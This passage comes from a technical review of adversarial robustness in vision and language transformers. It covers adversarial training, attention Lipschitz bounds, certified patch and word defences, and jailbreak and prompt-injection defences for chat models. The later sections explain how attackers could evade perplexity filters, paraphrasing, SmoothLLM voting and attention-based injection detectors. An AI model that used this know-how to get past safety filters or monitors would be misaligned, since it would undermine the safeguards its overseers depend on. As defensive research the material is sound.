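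All of these budgets are far too small for an adversarial patch. If an attacker sets all 768 colour values in one 16×16 square of a uniform mid-grey image to black or white, each value changes by 0.5, so the $\ell_1$ size of the change is 384 and its $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{768\times0.25}\approx13.9$. These are five and seven times the budgets in the tests above, and the $\ell_\infty$ size is about 32 times the training budget of 4/255. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore not evidence that a model resists patches. Wang, Li and colleagues tested only the three norms, so a developer worried about stickers would have to run patch attacks or include them in training.

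### Training text models on perturbed embeddings

With text, the inner maximum is a search over words, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. The common shortcut is to perturb the embeddings instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(e(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the list of token embeddings for text $x_i$. Gradient steps work here because the perturbed vectors need not match any real token. FreeLB, a widely used version, takes several steps on $\delta_i$. Each backward pass also gives a gradient for the weights, and FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once at the end, so none of the passes serves the attack alone.

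Adversarial training should give some protection against real word changes. Replacing one token with another moves its embedding by $e_{new}-e_{old}$. If that move is shorter than $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum covers it, so a model that is robust to every perturbation in that range is also robust to the swap.

The argument fails when a swap is longer than the training radius. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for HotFlip, "slow" is 0.57 from "dull" and "tedious" is 1.6 from it, so training with a radius of 1 covers the first swap but not the second. If the limit applies to the whole sentence, three swaps of length 0.6 exceed it, because $\sqrt{3\times0.36}\approx1.04$. A larger radius would include more synonyms, but perhaps also "exciting", and the model would then learn to ignore a word that should change its answer. No radius covers a misspelling that splits a word into more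 tokens, because shifting the existing embeddings cannot add a token.

Wang and Lin's benchmark shows that little of the robustness from adversarial training carries over to the TextFooler and TextBugger attacks. They trained models with five attack steps and a radius of 1, then ran both attacks on the finished models. The accuracies below are for BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, and the training times are for RoBERTa on the same data.

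| Training method | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1× |
| PGD on embeddings | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6× |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 34.3% | 4.2× |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 39.2% | 1.1× |
| High temperature (TTSO) | 41.6% | 50.9% | 1.1× |
| Variable temperature (TTSO++) | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1× |

TAVAT adapts the perturbation to individual tokens. It and the other two embedding methods gained two to four points against TextFooler, but on RoBERTa, FreeLB lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.4%. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less than full confidence in the correct label, did better than all three and adds almost no computation to training.

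Some researchers have tried to fit the permitted perturbations to real language. Two methods that Wang and Lin describe, ASCC and DNE, allow only weighted averages of a word's synonyms. This improves robustness, but the defender has to list the synonyms in advance, and the attacker may use others.

The large gains from high-temperature training deserve some suspicion. During training, TTSO divides the model's output scores by 10 before the softmax. To give the correct label a probability of 95%, the model must therefore score it about 29 higher than the other label. If the division is left out at test time, the same gap gives a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. TextFooler relies on drops in this probability to rank words, and for many words there would be no drop.

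Wang and Lin argue that the method corrects overconfidence and brings real robustness. But they ran both attacks at their default settings, and an attacker who rescaled the scores first might do much better. The variable version adds half the prediction's entropy to the temperature. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and about 10.35. This adjustment therefore seems unlikely to explain the extra two points.

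### Embeddings and hidden activations in chat models

In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues applied embedding perturbations to the safety training of chat models, and Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed hidden activations in later layers, which they call latent adversarial training. In outline, both first look for a perturbation that makes a harmful reply likely and then train the model to refuse in spite of it:

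$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(h+\delta),y_{harm}\big),\qquad
\min_\theta\;L\big(f_\theta(h+\delta^{*}),y_{refuse}\big)+\lambda L_{ordinary}.$$

Here $h$ stands for the embeddings or activations of a harmful request. The last term is needed to keep the model useful on ordinary prompts, because a model that refused everything would satisfy the first term.

Attacking activations takes far less compute than searching for an adversarial string. A greedy coordinate search with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step needs 256,000 forward passes for one string, while a ten-step attack on activations needs ten forward and ten backward passes.

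Perturbing hidden activations also addresses a weakness of perturbing embeddings. An adversarial suffix adds tokens instead of shifting existing ones, but it works by changing the activations at the template tokens that follow. Perturbing those activations directly can imitate a suffix without the need to find one. This will help only if real suffixes cause changes of a similar size in similar directions, and the results for text classifiers are a reason to check this with real token attacks.

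A more direct method is to train on attacked text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) did this for classifiers built on two families of language models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Each round attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and clean data. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or rose. Training on attacked text avoids the mismatch between embeddings and tokens, but the defender must spend compute on the search for attacks, and the examples reflect only the attacks that produced them.

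### Robust models as surrogates

In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported a side effect of adversarial training on other people's models. They computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small surrogate models and tested them on eight larger targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

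| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

A robust surrogate gave the attacker 35 more points against adversarially trained targets, but only six more against ordinary ones. Attacks between CNNs and ViTs also transferred better when the surrogate was robust. The tests used an attack budget of 16/255, eight times the training budget of 2/255, at which these targets could barely resist a well-aimed perturbation. The tests do not show how large the effect would be at 4/255 or for models with stronger training.

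Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training pushes models towards the same broad features, such as an animal's head and legs, and away from textures specific to one model. A perturbation that disturbs those shared features would then work on many models. Their evidence is a set of heatmaps for example images, which are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Mei and colleagues had seen the same kind of transfer from robust image encoders.

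Anyone who publishes the weights of a robust model therefore gives attackers white-box access to it and a better surrogate for attacking similar models. But withholding one more model would achieve little, because RobustBench already distributes many and an attacker can train a small surrogate. The finding matters more for testing, because a company that tested its adversarially trained classifier with only ordinary surrogates might measure 48% accuracy when a robust surrogate would have reduced it to 13%.

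## Can a transformer be built to resist attack?

Adversarial training changes a model's weights but keeps its design. Other defences change how attention works, add something to the input, or combine many predictions into one, and a few of them come with a proof of robustness.

### How far the output can move

A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $K$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

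$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. For $3x$ it is 3, while $e^x$ has none because its slope grows without limit.

If the Lipschitz constant $K$ of a model $f$ is known, it can be used to certify that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction. Suppose $f$ returns a score for each class and the top score leads the next by $m$. A change of length $\varepsilon$ in the input can alter the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$, so no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2K)$ can alter the prediction. With a lead of 2 and $K=10$, this distance is 0.14. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, so certifying the prediction against changes of that length, with the same lead, requires $K$ below 0.23.

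In Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, the authors proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant at all. Take one head and tokens that are single numbers. The output for token $i$ is $f_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$, and its derivative at $x_i=0$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=c\Big[\sum_j a_{ij}x_j^2-\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\Big)^2\Big]+a_{ii},$$

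where $c$ is the product of the query and key weights. The square brackets contain the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are.

Let the tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$, with $c=1$. The token at 0 gives each token a weight of one third, so the variance is $2t^2/3$. The derivative is 1 when $t=1$, 67 when $t=10$ and 6,667 when $t=100$. At $t=10$, moving the middle token from 0 to 0.1 shifts most of its attention to the token at 10, and its output jumps from 0 to about 5.8. Since $t$ can be as large as we like, no single $K$ works for every input. Adding learned offsets to the queries and keys doesn't change this.

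The same work proposes an alternative that compares queries and keys by distance:

$$b_{ij}=-\frac{\lVert x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad W_Q=W_K.$$

A distant token now gets almost no attention, so it can't add much to the variance. In the example with $t=10$, the outer tokens' weights fall from one third to about $e^{-100}$. This attention has a Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share one matrix. For $N$ tokens, the proven bound grows roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$.

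The bound is still large. For 197 tokens and $d_k=64$, it is about 24 times a factor that depends on the weight matrices. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so even if that factor were 1, twelve layers would give a bound above $10^{16}$, which is useless as a certificate for the whole network.

A finite constant also does not make a model hard to fool in practice. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, compared distance-based attention with ordinary attention on three vision transformers and three datasets. Under a two-step PGD attack, the distance-based version was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons. For example, a small ViT on CIFAR-10 kept 13.4% accuracy with distance-based attention and 22.4% with ordinary attention.

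### Bounds for tokens of limited size

The tokens in a real transformer can't grow without limit, because a normalisation layer rescales them before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore studied inputs whose $n$ tokens all have length at most $R$. For one head they proved

$$K\le\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

where $A$ is the product of the query and key matrices divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a matrix's largest singular value. With $\lVert W_V\rVert=1$, $\lVert A\rVert R^2=100$ and 197 tokens, the bound is about 4,900. It grows as $\sqrt n$, so an input four times as long has a bound twice as large.

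They also give a bound that does not depend on length at all:

$$K\le\lVert W_V\rVert\,(1+3\lVert A\rVert R^2)\,e^{2\lVert A\rVert R^2}.$$

With the same numbers it exceeds $10^{89}$, so it becomes the better of the two only for sequences far longer than any in use.

The $\sqrt n$ growth can actually occur and is not just a weakness of the proof. If one token supplies the output of all $n$ queries, a small change in its value changes every output by the same amount, so the total change is $\sqrt n$ times as large. Lovisotto and colleagues create this situation with their Attention-Fool attack.

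Castin and colleagues found that attention's sensitivity grew more slowly, close to $n^{1/4}$, on extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. At that rate, a text has to be 16 times as long for attention to become twice as sensitive. They then built token vectors that did reach $\sqrt n$, but these were inputs to a single attention layer, and there may be no sentence that produces them. Trained GPT-2 was an exception. Its sensitivity could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because its token vectors were larger in longer texts.

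Later work has refined the bounds for restricted inputs, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still describes dot-product attention as only locally Lipschitz.

### Limiting single attention links

A designer can also try to stop any one token from dominating attention, without proving anything about the whole model. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021), a workshop paper by Mu and Wagner, proposed changing self-attention to do this. The simplest change of this kind is a cap on each attention weight. With a cap of 0.05, a token the attacker controls that would have received 94% of a query's attention gets 5%. But an adversarial patch that covers 16 image patches could still receive 80%, so the cap needs testing against large patches as well as small ones.

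In *Understanding and Defending Patched-Based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu et al. (2023) use attention to find adversarial patches. They observed that these patches are active in only a few layers, and they report detecting more than 95% of the patches. An attacker who knew this could try to spread a patch's effect over more layers.

In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much text models depend on individual attention links. Their method, HackAttend, blocks links inside BERT without changing the words. It ranks the layers and heads by how far the correct answer's probability falls when each is fully masked. Within a head, it uses the gradient to choose 1% of the links and removes them before the softmax. It works through the heads in order until the answer changes. The last column of the table shows the success rate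 when the layers, heads and links were chosen at random.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues (DREAM) | 64.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| Choosing a story's ending (HellaSwag) | 39.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 51.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.9% | 67.8% | 27.4% | – |

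The three tasks with success rates near 100% are multiple-choice tasks on which BERT was already weak, and random masking changed most of its correct answers too. The attack also gets many attempts per question. These results reflect the model's uncertainty as much as the importance of the chosen links.

The 1% figure may also be too low. ReClor inputs have at most 128 tokens, so 1% of one head's links is at most about 164, or 655 across four answer options, but the reported average is 2,151 changed links per attacked head.

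Liong and colleagues suggest that film reviews were less affected by the attack because a few key words determine the sentiment. Reviews are also much shorter, averaging 25 tokens compared with 75 to 125 for the other tasks, so the attack removed far fewer links.

HackAttend needs access to the model's internals, and Liong and colleagues present it as a way of studying models, not as a realistic attack. Their defence, S-Attend, masks random attention links during training so the model learns not to rely on any one of them. They report that it withstands text attacks about as well as adversarial training does. That may not be much protection, since adversarial training on embeddings helped BERT little in Wang and Lin's benchmark.

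### Penalising sensitivity during training

The Attention-Regularized Transformer (ART), by Bouri and colleagues, keeps standard attention and adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $Z_{if}$ be feature $f$ of the attention output at position $i$, and $X_{jg}$ feature $g$ of the input token at position $j$. The method looks for a number $S_{ifjg}$ that is at least as large as the derivative between them for every permitted input:

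$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}\right|\le S_{ifjg}.$$

To compute it, the algorithm starts from the range of each input value and works out the possible ranges of the queries, keys, logits, attention weights and finally the derivative. Training then minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{i,f,j,g}S_{ifjg},$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

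The table shows the reported accuracy of BERT on two text tasks and a small ViT on CIFAR-10. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The image attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| Model and data | Attack | Ordinary training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | None | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 10.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, IMDB | BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 72.9% |
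| BERT, IMDB | TextBugger | 5.3% | 78.3% |
| BERT, QNLI | None | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| BERT, QNLI | TextFooler | 5.8% | 64.5% |
| BERT, QNLI | BERT-Attack | 3.5% | 43.4% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | None | 87.1% | 85.1% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Two-step PGD | 22.4% | 48.3% |

These gains required almost no extra training time on IMDB. An epoch took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training, 20.44 for FreeLB and 45.56 for PGD on embeddings. On images, ART took 1.25 times as long as ordinary training.

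The image results are much weaker than they look, because two steps of PGD are a very mild test. Mo and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-B also kept 48.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but under the stronger AutoAttack. Bouri and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack, a long PGD run or an attack adapted to the penalty. The text attacks queried the defended model but used their standard settings.

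The penalty also may not measure sensitivity reliably. It applies to the attention output before multiplication by the matrix $W_O$. If training made the value matrix 1,000 times smaller and $W_O$ 1,000 times larger, the layer would compute the same function, but the penalty would fall by a factor of 1,000. The drop in the total for one layer of the ViT, from 833 to 0.04, therefore does not alone show that the network became less sensitive.

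For a 256-token text, one BERT head has about 3.2 billion values of $S$, and BERT has 144 heads. Computing all of these values could hardly add less than 1% to the training time, so the code probably uses an approximation. If so, the formal guarantee would not apply to the quantity that training reduced.

Bouri and colleagues also claim certified robustness, reporting that 93.8% of predictions on IMDB cannot change within a distance of 1 in embedding space. They approximate the sensitivity term in this calculation, so the result is an estimate, not a proof. A related proposition wrongly takes the largest single $S$ as the Lipschitz constant. If 1,000 input values each have a sensitivity of 0.01 and all move by 0.1, the output can move by 1, but the proposition would allow only 0.001. The reported clean accuracy on IMDB is also inconsistent, at 91.9% in the main results and above 99% in a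 study of different values of $\lambda$.

### Adding secret tokens

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, leave every weight of a vision transformer as it is and add ten trained tokens to its input. If $r$ stands for these tokens and $f$ for the features that the model computes, training maximises

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x_{adv}]),f(x)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. The first term keeps the features of a clean image close to what they were, and the second pulls the features of an attacked image back towards those of the clean one.

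Training changes only the ten tokens, so it takes very little compute. It needed 1,600 images and about 200 steps, or about 6,200 gradient computations including those for the attacks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for four sizes of DINOv2.

| Model | Clean, original | Clean, with tokens | PGD, original | PGD, with tokens | AutoAttack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
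| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 63.1% | – |

In these tests, however, the attacker used the original model, without the extra tokens, to compute the altered images. This is in effect a transfer attack from the undefended model to the defended one, although Pulfer and colleagues call it a white-box attack because the attacker knows all the weights. An attacker who had the tokens could include them when computing the gradient, and nobody has shown how much accuracy would remain.

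The perturbations were also smaller than the stated budget of 8/255 allowed. Pulfer and colleagues kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio at 40 decibels or more, which limits the typical change to about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale. Changing every pixel value by the full eight steps would give a ratio of 30 decibels.

The defence depends on keeping the tokens secret, and Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar ones, because training them is so quick. The defender could vary the number of tokens or the layers that receive them, but an attacker could optimise one image against many such variants.

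Pulfer and colleagues think the tokens work by restoring a few unusually large activations that the attack disturbs. Their evidence is one image for each of three models. The attack lowered these activations in two of the models but raised them in the third, DeiT-III.

### A guarantee against patches

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) presents a certified patch defence that does not depend on secrecy or on the choice of attack. It builds on derandomised smoothing, an earlier method that classifies many copies of an image, each with all but a narrow vertical strip hidden, and picks the class predicted for the most copies.

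A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 such copies, one for each starting position, with strips wrapping around at the edge. If the strips are $b$ pixels wide, a square adversarial patch of side $m$ can appear in at most

$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

of them. In every other copy the patch is hidden, so it cannot affect the vote. At worst, the attacker takes $\Delta$ votes from the winning class and gives them all to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by $2\Delta$. If the lead is larger than that, no patch of this size can change the result, wherever it is and whatever it shows.

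A patch of 32×32 pixels covers about 2% of the image. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, the patch can touch $32+19-1=50$ copies, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If 170 copies vote for "dog", 40 for "cat" and 14 for other classes, the lead is 130, and "dog" still wins by 120 to 90 after losing 50 votes to "cat". With 150 votes for "dog" and 60 for "cat", the lead is only 90. The defence cannot certify this image because an attacker could change the vote to 100 for "dog" and 110 for "cat".

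Vision transformers suit this method because their global attention can connect the visible parts of a strip at once. On images reduced to a strip, a small ViT was up to 12 points more accurate than a ResNet-50.

A transformer can also skip the hidden part of each copy, whereas a ResNet processes the full image every time. The transformer first adds the position vectors, so each token still carries its place in the image, and then drops every token whose image patch is fully hidden. A 19-pixel strip usually crosses two of the 14 columns of image patches, which leaves 28 tokens and the class token instead of 197. This cuts the computation in the feed-forward layers to about a seventh, and the computation for comparing every query with every key to about a forty-sixth.

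The table gives ImageNet results from 2021. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and with a large enough lead that no 32×32 patch could change the classification. The times are for 1,024 images.

| Model | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 81.8% | – | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
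| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

Wider strips raise the required lead from 100 votes to 136, but the model classifies them more accurately, so certified accuracy hardly changes. Using only every tenth strip makes the defence about ten times faster and lowers certified accuracy by 1.4 points. The defence is still about three times slower than an undefended ViT-B.

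The ViT-B with 19-pixel strips had a certified accuracy of 43.8% against patches covering 1% of the image, which means that no patch of that size can push its accuracy on the test images below 43.8%. The guarantee also applies to 16×16 patches, the size Attention-Fool used to reduce an ordinary ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1%, although the two studies used different test images.

The defence lowers ViT-B's clean accuracy by 9 to 14 points, and the proof covers only one small patch. Two separate 32×32 patches could touch 100 copies, so the lead would have to exceed 200 of the 224 votes. An 80×80 patch, the largest size Shao tested, would require a lead of more than 196. The proof does not cover a small change to every pixel, because that alters all the copies.

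### Guarantees against changed words

The same reasoning works for text if the defence hides words instead of pixels. Suppose it repeatedly shows a classifier four random words of a 20-word review and takes the most common answer. If an attacker changes one word, that word appears in 20% of the samples, so the attack can't change an answer that leads by more than 40 percentage points. Two changed words affect about 37% of the samples, and the lead must then exceed 74 points. It is therefore hard to certify an answer against more than a few substitutions. The defence also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

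The defence RanMASK (2021) randomly masks words in the input. SAFER (2020) instead replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote over the model's predictions. It can then certify that swaps within its synonym list will not change the result. Bouri and colleagues object that methods of this kind often assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. SAFER's certificate does not cover misspellings or words outside its list.

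In one comparison on IMDB, BERT kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS, a 2024 smoothing method that covers more kinds of text change than the other two. These figures are only upper limits on robustness. Certified accuracy is a lower limit and can be far below the accuracy a model keeps under TextFooler.

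## Do input filters and detectors survive attackers who know about them?

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and a company that rents access to one usually can't change its weights. Many defences therefore leave the weights alone and inspect the prompt, alter it, or monitor the model as it processes the prompt. Each defence relies on some property that distinguishes attacks from ordinary prompts, so an attacker who can make an attack without that property gets past it.

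### Rejecting improbable text

Greedy coordinate search usually produces gibberish, and a language model assigns gibberish a low probability. A perplexity filter uses this to reject suspicious prompts. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose an 80-token request has a perplexity of 20 and the attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60, because most of the tokens averaged are ordinary text. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches of the prompt separately.

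In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on five chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without a suffix, so the filters let those requests through and flagged only text with higher perplexity. At most 1% of the optimised suffixes got through.

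On average, the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. On one model, Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many harmless prompts untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead. The filters need little extra computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities they use when it processes the prompt.

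An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings that are both effective and probable. When Jain and colleagues tried this, most strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and putting more weight on probability made the attack useless. Ten-token strings did better than 20-token strings. They worked 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% could have done both.

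This result depends on the search producing improbable text. An attacker who writes a persuasive request in plain English, or has another language model write it, avoids producing such text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that PAIR, an attack of this kind, lost only 32% of its success to a perplexity filter, while greedy coordinate search lost nearly all of it. *LinkPrompt* (2024) found a similar pattern for triggers against text classifiers, where more natural triggers mostly survived a perplexity-based filter better than less natural ones.

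### Rewriting the prompt

Paraphrasing uses a second model to reword a request, which is meant to keep the meaning but lose the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix. Retokenisation keeps the text but splits it differently, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing", which should disrupt a suffix if it depends on particular tokens. Jain and colleagues paraphrased with GPT-3.5, and retokenised by randomly skipping 40% of the steps in which the tokeniser joins small pieces into larger ones. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

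| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests even without the suffix.

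These methods don't reject prompts, so they cause no false alarms, but they can worsen the answers to harmless requests. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15% and requires a call to another model for every prompt. Retokenisation needs less computation, but it lowered Vicuna's score on ordinary instructions from 54% to 48% and made prompts longer in tokens. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix, raising the rate from 6% to 11%.

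In a test on one ten-token string, Jain and colleagues found that an attacker with white-box access to the paraphraser could make it reproduce a chosen adversarial string exactly. This looks harder without that access, but a fluent attack doesn't need it, because a good paraphrase preserves the persuasive content along with the request.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate program classifies each reply as harmful or not, and the defence returns one of the replies in the majority class.

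The method assumes that adversarial strings are fragile. Suppose a 20-character string fails once two characters change, and each character changes independently with probability 0.1. The probability that one copy breaks the string is

$$\alpha=1-0.9^{20}-20(0.1)(0.9^{19})\approx0.61.$$

With five copies, the defence succeeds if at least three break the string, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=3}^{5}\binom5t\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{5-t}\approx0.70.$$

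Eleven copies raise this to about 0.77. Voting helps here because a single copy breaks the string more than half the time. If the string tolerates more edits, voting makes the defence worse:

| Changes needed to break the string | One copy breaks it | Majority of five copies break it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The defender could change more characters. At a rate of 0.2, one copy breaks the four-change string with probability 0.59, but the same edits also damage ordinary prompts.

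Real suffixes from greedy coordinate search were very fragile. With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM cut their success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Fluent requests lack this weakness because a model can usually still read a sentence with a few wrong letters. Against PAIR's fluent requests, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did much better on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as only moderately robust to such attacks and proposes changes that preserve the meaning instead.

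SmoothLLM runs the model once for each copy, so ten copies take about ten times as much computation as one answer. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2. A variant avoids much of this loss by using the copies only to check for an attack, then answering the unaltered prompt. The vote also depends on the judge, and Robey and colleagues note that some judges count a confused reply about meaningless text as harmful, which can make heavier edits look less effective.

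An adaptive attack ran greedy coordinate search on a differentiable approximation of the defence, but the resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is useful evidence about one search method, but it does not cover attacks that don't use suffixes.

### Watching where attention goes

Other detectors look inside the model. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, designed one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. They observed that the last input token normally gives certain heads' attention to the user's instruction, and that an injected instruction draws some of it away. Their focus score is

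$$FS=\frac1{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\;\sum_{i\in I}a_i^{l,h},$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the last token to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $H$ is a small set of heads. A low score suggests an attack.

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues compared 30 generated sentences with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if its average scores for the two groups differed by at least four times the sum of the groups' standard deviations. This left 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3.

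Attention Tracker scored an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on two benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input, and chance gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean emails could have an AUROC of 0.99. If 100 of 100,000 emails contained an attack, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

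Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, got much weaker results on AI agents, which call tools and read their output. Average AUROC was again 0.97 on one of the original benchmarks, but fell to 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, so the exact figure is uncertain. The security company HiddenLayer sponsored the work.

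The assumption about attention seems to fail in this setting. On Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, weights every head by how its score changes under attack. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo examples, but at most 0.65 when trained on different data.

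Hung and colleagues call the overhead negligible because the model computes attention anyway. Kawasaki and Lee measured little extra time, but storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Storing only the last token's weights could reduce memory use.

The attacks in these benchmarks were not designed to evade Attention Tracker. An attacker who knew about it could look for instructions that the model follows without shifting its attention much. The successful prefixes that Eddoubi and colleagues studied left most later-layer attention on the request, which is a reason to think such attacks exist.

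Topological detectors examine the shape of an attention pattern instead of its total. They link two tokens whenever the attention between them exceeds a threshold. As the threshold falls, more links appear, and loops form and later fill in. Persistent homology records when each loop forms and fills in. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of Vulnerability* that loops and higher-dimensional holes in the attention maps of BERT and similar models distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones.

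A filter built on this difference would need a threshold with a known false-alarm rate and a separate map to analyse for each head it used. *The Topological BERT* (2022) trained a classifier on such features. Only about half the attacks that fooled BERT on film reviews also fooled this classifier. But this was a transfer test, since the attacks targeted BERT, and an attacker who targeted the topological classifier might do better.

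### The lesson of obfuscated gradients

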